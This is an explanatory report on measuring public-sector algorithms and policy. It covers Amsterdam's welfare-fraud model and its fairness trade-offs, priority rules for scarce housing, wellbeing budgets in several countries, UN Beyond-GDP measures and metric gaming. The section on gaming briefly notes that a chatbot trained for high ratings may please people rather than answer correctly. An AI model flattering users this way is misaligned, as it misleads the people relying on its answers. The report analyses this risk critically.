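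Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, knowing what had gone wrong with childcare benefits. Caseworkers were sending many welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home, and more than half the investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

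The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

Amsterdam had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compared several definitions, using results the city supplied for the first version of the model.

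| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harder on Dutch ones. Better engineering can't make this conflict go away, because the measures are linked:

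share of innocent people flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [w ÷ (1 − w)] × c

Here p is the share of a group whose applications need investigating, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and c is the share of problem applications the model catches. In these results p works out at about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Suppose an improved model caught 60% of the problems in both groups and a third of its flags were wrong in both. It would still flag 27% of innocent Dutch applicants and 45% of innocent non-Dutch ones. (The values of p come from investigators' own judgements, so they may be biased too.)

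Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data so that problem cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. It weighted cases with no problem the opposite way. This nearly closed the gap between the two nationality groups but widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

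From June to August 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding real problems. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

A threshold set too low plausibly explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data would have been too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the new bias.

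The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023, though project staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimates that it spent €535,000, which the forecast savings would have covered in under three months. If Amsterdam had looked only at savings, it would have had a strong reason to continue. It stopped because it had also set tests for bias and accuracy, and had tried the system on only a small number of people before checking the results.

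The process remained unfair after Amsterdam dropped the model and went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the model from the start, partly because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, even a model that caught 90% of fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag 27 fraudsters and 97 honest people among 1,000 applicants.

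### Ranking people when there isn't enough

A well-designed system with a generous aim can still leave most people without help if the government has too little to give out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways to share a limited supply. Under strict ranking, everyone in the first category gets help before anyone in the second. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the supply, so a person's chance is:

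chance = category's share × places available ÷ people in the category

The chance can't be more than 1. Suppose a city has 1,000 homeless people, 400 in families and 600 single, and gives families priority.

| Homes available | Strict ranking: families / single people | 70:30 shares: families / single people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5% / 0% | 8.75% / 2.5% |
| 500 | 100% / 16.7% | 87.5% / 25% |

The city houses the same number of people whether it ranks applicants or holds a lottery. Ranking can direct homes to those in most need, which a lottery can't, and Moon and Guha acknowledge that ignoring large differences in need may be unacceptable. But ranking also makes a person's chances depend heavily on the category they fall into, especially when homes are few.

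That can produce gaps between groups that nobody meant to rank. Moon and Guha applied both methods to shelter figures from a large North American city, again giving families priority over single adults. If only 5% of people got housing, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else, simply because more of the claimants were in families. The gap is about one percentage point, but it gives claimants a 26% better chance of getting a home. With 70:30 shares, that advantage falls to 13%.

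The example is deliberately simple. Moon and Guha picked the 70:30 split arbitrarily, and they assume that everyone within a category has an equal chance. They also don't test whether families benefit more from a home than single adults do. They warn against treating better targeting as a substitute for resources, which a badly chosen success metric would encourage. A city that measured how often it followed the ranking could score 100% with 500 homes, 50 or 5. If it instead counted the people in families who were still homeless, it would find 0, 350 and at least 395.

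## Does steering by wellbeing or by several measures work better?

A city could avoid that mistake by measuring what happens to people instead of how well it follows its own rules. New Zealand, Wales, Bhutan and Britain have tried this across government by writing wellbeing into budgets, laws or spending appraisals. This has influenced some decisions, but it's hard to find a large budget that it has clearly changed. Carnegie UK's *Budgeting for Wellbeing* (2025), an international review, finds that most governments have not meaningfully applied wellbeing principles to their budgeting.

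### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand published its first "wellbeing budget" in May 2019 and four more by 2023. In Carnegie UK's *Putting Wellbeing at the heart of government*, the finance minister at the time wrote that officials had used wellbeing data to set priorities, analyse proposals and make trade-offs. The priorities were a low-emissions economy, social and economic opportunities, Māori and Pacific peoples' opportunities, child poverty and mental health. The Conversation's *Australia's wellbeing budget* reports that each priority got extra money every year up to 2022.

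A 2020 law made the approach mandatory by requiring the finance minister to state the government's wellbeing objectives before each budget, explain how they would support long-term wellbeing, and report afterwards on how they had guided decisions. The Treasury also had to publish a wellbeing report every four years. But the law set no indicators or targets, and ministers could choose any objective they thought would support long-term wellbeing. In 2024, a new coalition government declared that its general policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives.

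The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) casts doubt on whether the law achieved its purpose. It cites an assessment by Derek Gill, who found no appreciable difference in major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. The Conversation's *Australia vs New Zealand* is more positive, arguing that public discussion of wellbeing partly explains the 2021 budget's higher spending on children and mental health. Both could be right if the discussion shifted only modest sums. But a government that cared about child poverty would probably have spent more on it anyway, and we can't observe what New Zealand would have spent without the discussion.

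*Delivering Wellbeing*, from the New Zealand Initiative, a business-backed think tank, makes a more practical criticism. The 2019 budget committed NZ$1.9 billion to mental health but gave little detail on how to evaluate the programmes, so even if mental health improved, officials wouldn't know which services to expand. It also froze funding for the national statistics agency, even though the government expected many more people to use the agency's data.

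In 2025 the Treasury compared removing the wellbeing duties with tightening them, for example by making ministers state outcomes that the public could hold them to. It scored both options against the existing law, giving double weight to how well each kept the public informed.

| Criterion | Remove the duties | Tighten the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Public better informed (double weight) | + | + |
| Comparable over time | − | + |
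| Flexible for governments | + | − |
| Likely to last | + | − |
| Treasury's overall mark | ++ | + |

If a plus is worth 1 and a minus −1, removal wins 3 to 1. But the Treasury marked tighter duties down on the last two criteria for much the same reason, that future governments would dislike the constraint. Counting that drawback only once produces a tie at 2. In a scoring system with four criteria and one stated weight, the choice of criteria had already decided much of the result.

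The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which took effect on 1 July, removed the wellbeing requirements and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading. DPA (2025), a disability organisation, had objected that repeal would reduce accountability and deprive disabled people of useful data. Governments may still set wellbeing objectives, and the Treasury can keep using its Living Standards Framework, a set of wellbeing measures.

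That framework is older than the wellbeing budgets. It began under the centre-right National Party, which wanted to spend early on people who might otherwise depend on the state for life (Ortynsky, Farag and Mou, *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*, 2025). The Social Investment Agency's present standards for measuring outcomes continue that idea. The part that ties money to measured results for particular people has therefore survived under both main parties. The rest may yet return, because the ruling coalition now needs a centrist party's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

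### Wales's law for future generations

Wales went further and put public bodies under a permanent duty. The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires councils, health boards and others to set wellbeing objectives and take steps to meet them. The Auditor General must examine each body at least once in each reporting period. A Future Generations Commissioner advises the bodies and can make recommendations, but can't overrule their decisions.

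The best-known decision linked to the Act came in June 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new 14-mile stretch of motorway around Newport. A planning inspector had recommended the road after a long public inquiry, but the commissioner at the time had argued that it conflicted with the Act. Drakeford cited the cost, about £1.4 billion, and the damage to protected wetlands, and he gave the environment more weight than the inspector had. The Act probably strengthened the case against the road, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop it.

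Smaller effects are easier to see. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) notes that all 13 public services boards, which bring local agencies together, are now assessing climate risks, up from half before the commissioner's 2025 report. These assessments are outputs, and it will take years to learn whether they protect people from flooding.

After ten years of the Act, Audit Wales found public bodies "having different conversations" and some real changes in practice, but not the system-wide change the Act was meant to bring. A Welsh Parliament committee was more critical in March 2026, finding that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first and that the Act lacks the power to hold them to account, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). Committee member Mick Antoniw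 had warned that the law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reports. The commissioner, Derek Walker, is proud of the Act but told the BBC in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* that Wales is not on target for its health, climate and nature goals.

The Welsh and New Zealand laws aren't a fair test of wellbeing as a metric, because nobody lost money or a job when wellbeing failed to improve. Wales had tolerated missed hospital targets in much the same way.

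### Screening in Bhutan and appraisal in Britain

Bhutan tested draft policies for their effects on wellbeing. Its Gross National Happiness Commission had officials score each draft on 22 criteria, such as stress, equity and water pollution. A score of 1 meant a harmful effect, 2 an uncertain one, 3 no effect and 4 a good one. A policy needed 66 points to pass, the equivalent of scoring "no effect" on every criterion.

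In the best-known case, most of the officials involved reportedly favoured joining the World Trade Organization before they scored the idea, and most opposed it afterwards. This is better evidence of an effect than anything from New Zealand because the same people changed their minds, although the discussion may have mattered more than the scores. The scoring is also lenient. A policy that does good on ten criteria, harm on five and neither on the other seven scores 40 + 5 + 21 = 66, which is enough to pass.

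The country's happiness index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.781 in 2022, but incomes and services were improving too, so the rise can't be credited to the screening. The government dissolved the commission in a 2022 reorganisation.

Britain's method is the least visible of the four. Treasury guidance lets analysts include WELLBYs in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, so they can compare wellbeing directly with money. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a £2 million project breaks even on wellbeing alone if it produces about 154 WELLBYs, or 125 to 200 across the Treasury's range of values. This gives a small project a clear test, which neither the New Zealand nor the Welsh law does. But analysts choose whether to include WELLBYs, and ministers weigh the result against many other factors, so an outsider can rarely tell whether the estimate changed a decision.

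All these methods could apply to AI, though the AI programmes described so far used other measures of success. DWP asked staff in its Copilot trial about their job satisfaction, and Toronto's CHARTWatch is credited with reducing unexpected deaths. Both measures are closer to wellbeing than a count of licences, but neither programme measured the life satisfaction of patients or the public. A ministry could add a life-satisfaction question at little cost to the trial of any tool that reaches enough people.

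### The United Nations' search for an alternative to GDP

In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General asked the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, a panel of economists and statisticians, to recommend a limited set of measures to use alongside GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes 31, including household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and trust in other people. Nearly half come from the UN's existing development goals, so many countries already have the data.

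The group argues that it "would be myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. Its dashboard shows only outcomes, so it leaves out anything the group considers an "enabler" of wellbeing, including technological capacity. If Canada raised business adoption of AI from 12% to 60%, the adoption itself would not improve the country's results on the dashboard, except perhaps by increasing its stock of software and equipment.

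The experts couldn't agree on a single headline number. One candidate would adjust household income for inequality, with a bonus for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and a penalty for the rest. A simple version could be:

adjusted income = income per head × (1 − G) ÷ (1 − reference G)

If the reference Gini is 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 would score $21,875 with a Gini of 0.30 and $18,125 with a Gini of 0.42. The other candidate would also lower a country's score for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. For some of these, nobody has yet estimated how much people would give up for an improvement.

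Governments are just as divided. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions over the summer and summarised them in September. Some submitters wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on 10 November and are meant to produce a General Assembly resolution. So far no government has to use any of the 31 measures, although Mexico has matched 21 of them to its own. During the experts' consultations, many people warned that an overly complicated system would leave GDP as the default. That seems a real danger, since GDP is published every quarter and the data for several of the proposed measures are two to four years late.

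### Four ways to choose between three AI tools

A minister with several measures still has to make one choice. Suppose a benefits office can afford one of three AI tools:

- **Automatic decisions** saves the most staff time, but unusual claims wait longer.
- **Document finder** collects missing papers for caseworkers.
- **Benefits adviser** finds people who are missing out on money and helps them claim.

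The figures below are invented and cover one year. The savings to taxpayers are net of the cost of the tool and any extra benefits. Taxpayers have the median income, and claimants have half of it.

| Tool | Taxpayers' savings | Extra money for claimants | Disabled claimants paid on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions | £10 million | £0 | 88% |
| Document finder | £6 million | £1 million | 96% |
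| Benefits adviser | £1 million | £4 million | 93% |

Four common designs lead to different choices.

| Design | Rule used here | Choice | Where the value judgement lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index with weights | 60% savings, 20% for each other measure | Automatic decisions | The weights and the scales |
| Dashboard without weights | Show all three figures | None | Which figures to show, and who decides |
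| One goal with a minimum | Most savings with at least 95% paid on time | Document finder | The level of the minimum |
| Distributional weights | Add up the money, counting claimants' pounds 2.46 times | Benefits adviser | The value of a pound to a poorer person, and what has no price |

**The index.** The index puts each measure on a common scale, from 0 for the worst of the three tools to 1 for the best. Automatic decisions scores 0.60 overall, the document finder 0.58 and the benefits adviser 0.33. The document finder scores higher than automatic decisions if savings get less than about 58% of the weight and the other measures share the rest equally. Zoundi, who works on human development at the UN, recommends testing any composite index this way, because its results can depend heavily on the method.

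The scales are easier to overlook. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the document finder wins. But the winner changes if a supplier then offers a fourth tool that saves £1 million, gives claimants nothing and pays only 60% of disabled claimants on time. Even if nobody would buy this tool, it lowers the bottom of the on-time scale to 60%, so paying 88% on time scores 0.78 instead of 0, and automatic decisions wins. Officials can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before they see any bids.

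An index that adds up scores also lets a very good result hide a very bad one. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* warns that simple averages can mask weaknesses in this way, and favours methods that only partly let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Multiplying the scores is one such method. The document finder would then rank first under any positive weights, because every other tool scores zero on at least one measure and therefore zero overall.

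A dashboard can't rule out any of the tools, because each is best on one measure. This is accurate, but it leaves the choice to whoever reads the figures, who doesn't have to explain it. The choice of measures also matters. If the dashboard left out claimants' money, the benefits adviser would look worse than the document finder on every remaining measure, and a minister would have no reason to consider it.

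A minimum level is easy to write into a contract, because a supplier can aim for savings and an auditor can check the minimum. Officials can also calculate what it costs. If the office has 10,000 disabled claimants, requiring 95% on time means choosing the document finder over automatic decisions. That gets 800 more of them paid on time and costs taxpayers £4 million, or £5,000 for each additional person paid on time, although £1 million of that goes to claimants as benefits. With a minimum of 85% the office would buy automatic decisions, and with 97% it could buy nothing.

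A government can also set minimums instead of maximizing any measure. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue that AI should develop within an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits, instead of pursuing endless growth. For the benefits office, this would mean accepting any tool that meets the minimum on every measure. That approach reduces the pressure to push one measure to an extreme, but the office still needs a way to choose if two tools pass.

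**Distributional weights.** If each pound to claimants counts as £2.46, the benefits adviser is worth £10.8 million, automatic decisions £10 million and the document finder £8.5 million. The weight comes from the Treasury's exponent of 1.3. With any exponent below about 1.17, automatic decisions would be worth the most. The calculation leaves out late payments, but that hardly matters here. The document finder gets 300 more disabled claimants paid on time than the benefits adviser does, so each on-time payment would have to be worth about £8,000 to change the choice.

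For AI that a public office buys, one main goal with firm minimums looks the most practical of the four. It gives suppliers a clear aim and protects what people have thought to measure, without requiring officials to decide exactly how much money a delay is worth. If officials used income-weighted benefits as the main goal, they would choose the benefits adviser if the minimum were 90% and the document finder if it were 95%. The design doesn't protect anything that lacks a minimum, and a minimum creates the same temptation at the threshold as English hospital targets did.

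### Can broad measures be gamed?

National indices are usually too slow and too coarse to judge a single AI system. A government can instead name one outcome for each system in advance, as Deonandan proposed for Canada, and introduce the system in some offices first. New Zealand could have done the same with its mental-health funding. For a slow outcome such as child poverty, officials will also need an earlier sign, like the number of families who received money they had been missing out on. They should later check whether that sign predicted the outcome.

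Offices can game surveys too. Suppose an office approves 80% of claims, and people rate the service 8 out of 10 if it approves their claim and 3 if it refuses. The average is 7. An office that surveys only people receiving payments can report 8, and its score won't fall however many claims it wrongly refuses. A chatbot trained to get high ratings may also learn to please people instead of giving them correct but unwelcome answers. The best protection is for a statistics agency to survey a random sample of everyone who applied, including those who gave up, some months later. This costs more and misses people who never applied.

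A government that tracks several measures may also be tempted to pick the most flattering one. If it tests an AI programme that has no effect against 31 unrelated measures, it has about a 54% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement by luck. Real measures often move together, so the true chance would usually be lower. Publishing the main outcome in advance prevents officials from choosing a lucky result afterwards, but someone outside the department still needs to approve the choice of outcome.

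New Zealand's coalition could relabel its existing goals, so it didn't need a lucky result. Narrow metrics can have the same problem, since China's penetration rate is undefined and leaves officials at least as much freedom as a wellbeing dashboard would.

Pairing measures that conflict, such as speed and accuracy, is often the simplest protection. An office could promise to decide 90% of claims within 20 days and to get no more than 3% wrong. It would then gain little by rushing, as long as someone independent measures the errors. Re-examining 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would be enough to estimate an error rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. These two measures would still miss people whom the form discouraged from applying, so the office might need a third, such as the share of eligible people who receive the benefit. With more than a handful of measures, staff would have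 trouble telling which mattered.

### Who should set the weights?

UN experts describe several ways to choose weights for an index. Statisticians can derive them from patterns in the data, but those patterns show which measures move together, not which ones matter. Equal weights are easy to explain but arbitrary. Experts or the public can discuss what the weights should be, but the answer depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the question. Researchers can also infer weights from people's choices or from what seems to affect their life satisfaction, but this is difficult to do well.

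Another possibility is to let people try different rules and vote on them. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Groups of four played an online game for money. Players started with different numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. After playing under two rules, players voted on which to use in a further round.

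Three of the rules came from familiar ideas about fairness. Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while the other three have two each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

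The researchers then had AI design a fourth rule. They built simulated players that copied how people had played and voted, and trained the AI to find a rule that would win as many votes as possible. Its rule mostly rewarded people for contributing a large share of what they had, and gave very little back to those who kept most of their coins. When real players voted, it won a majority against each of the other three rules.

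The experiment shows that a government can use AI to design a policy by choosing how people will decide on the formula, rather than choosing the formula itself. Voters had also experienced both rules, though only for a few minutes, whereas most people asked to weigh health against income in a consultation haven't experienced the options.

But votes are a success metric too, and the software optimized for them as it would for any other. In a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, a rule can win by pleasing the poorer players at the rich player's expense. Disabled claimants are a minority, so a vote among everyone who uses a benefits office could leave them waiting longest. A government could guard against this by setting a legal minimum for on-time payment and letting people vote only on how to share the gains above it.
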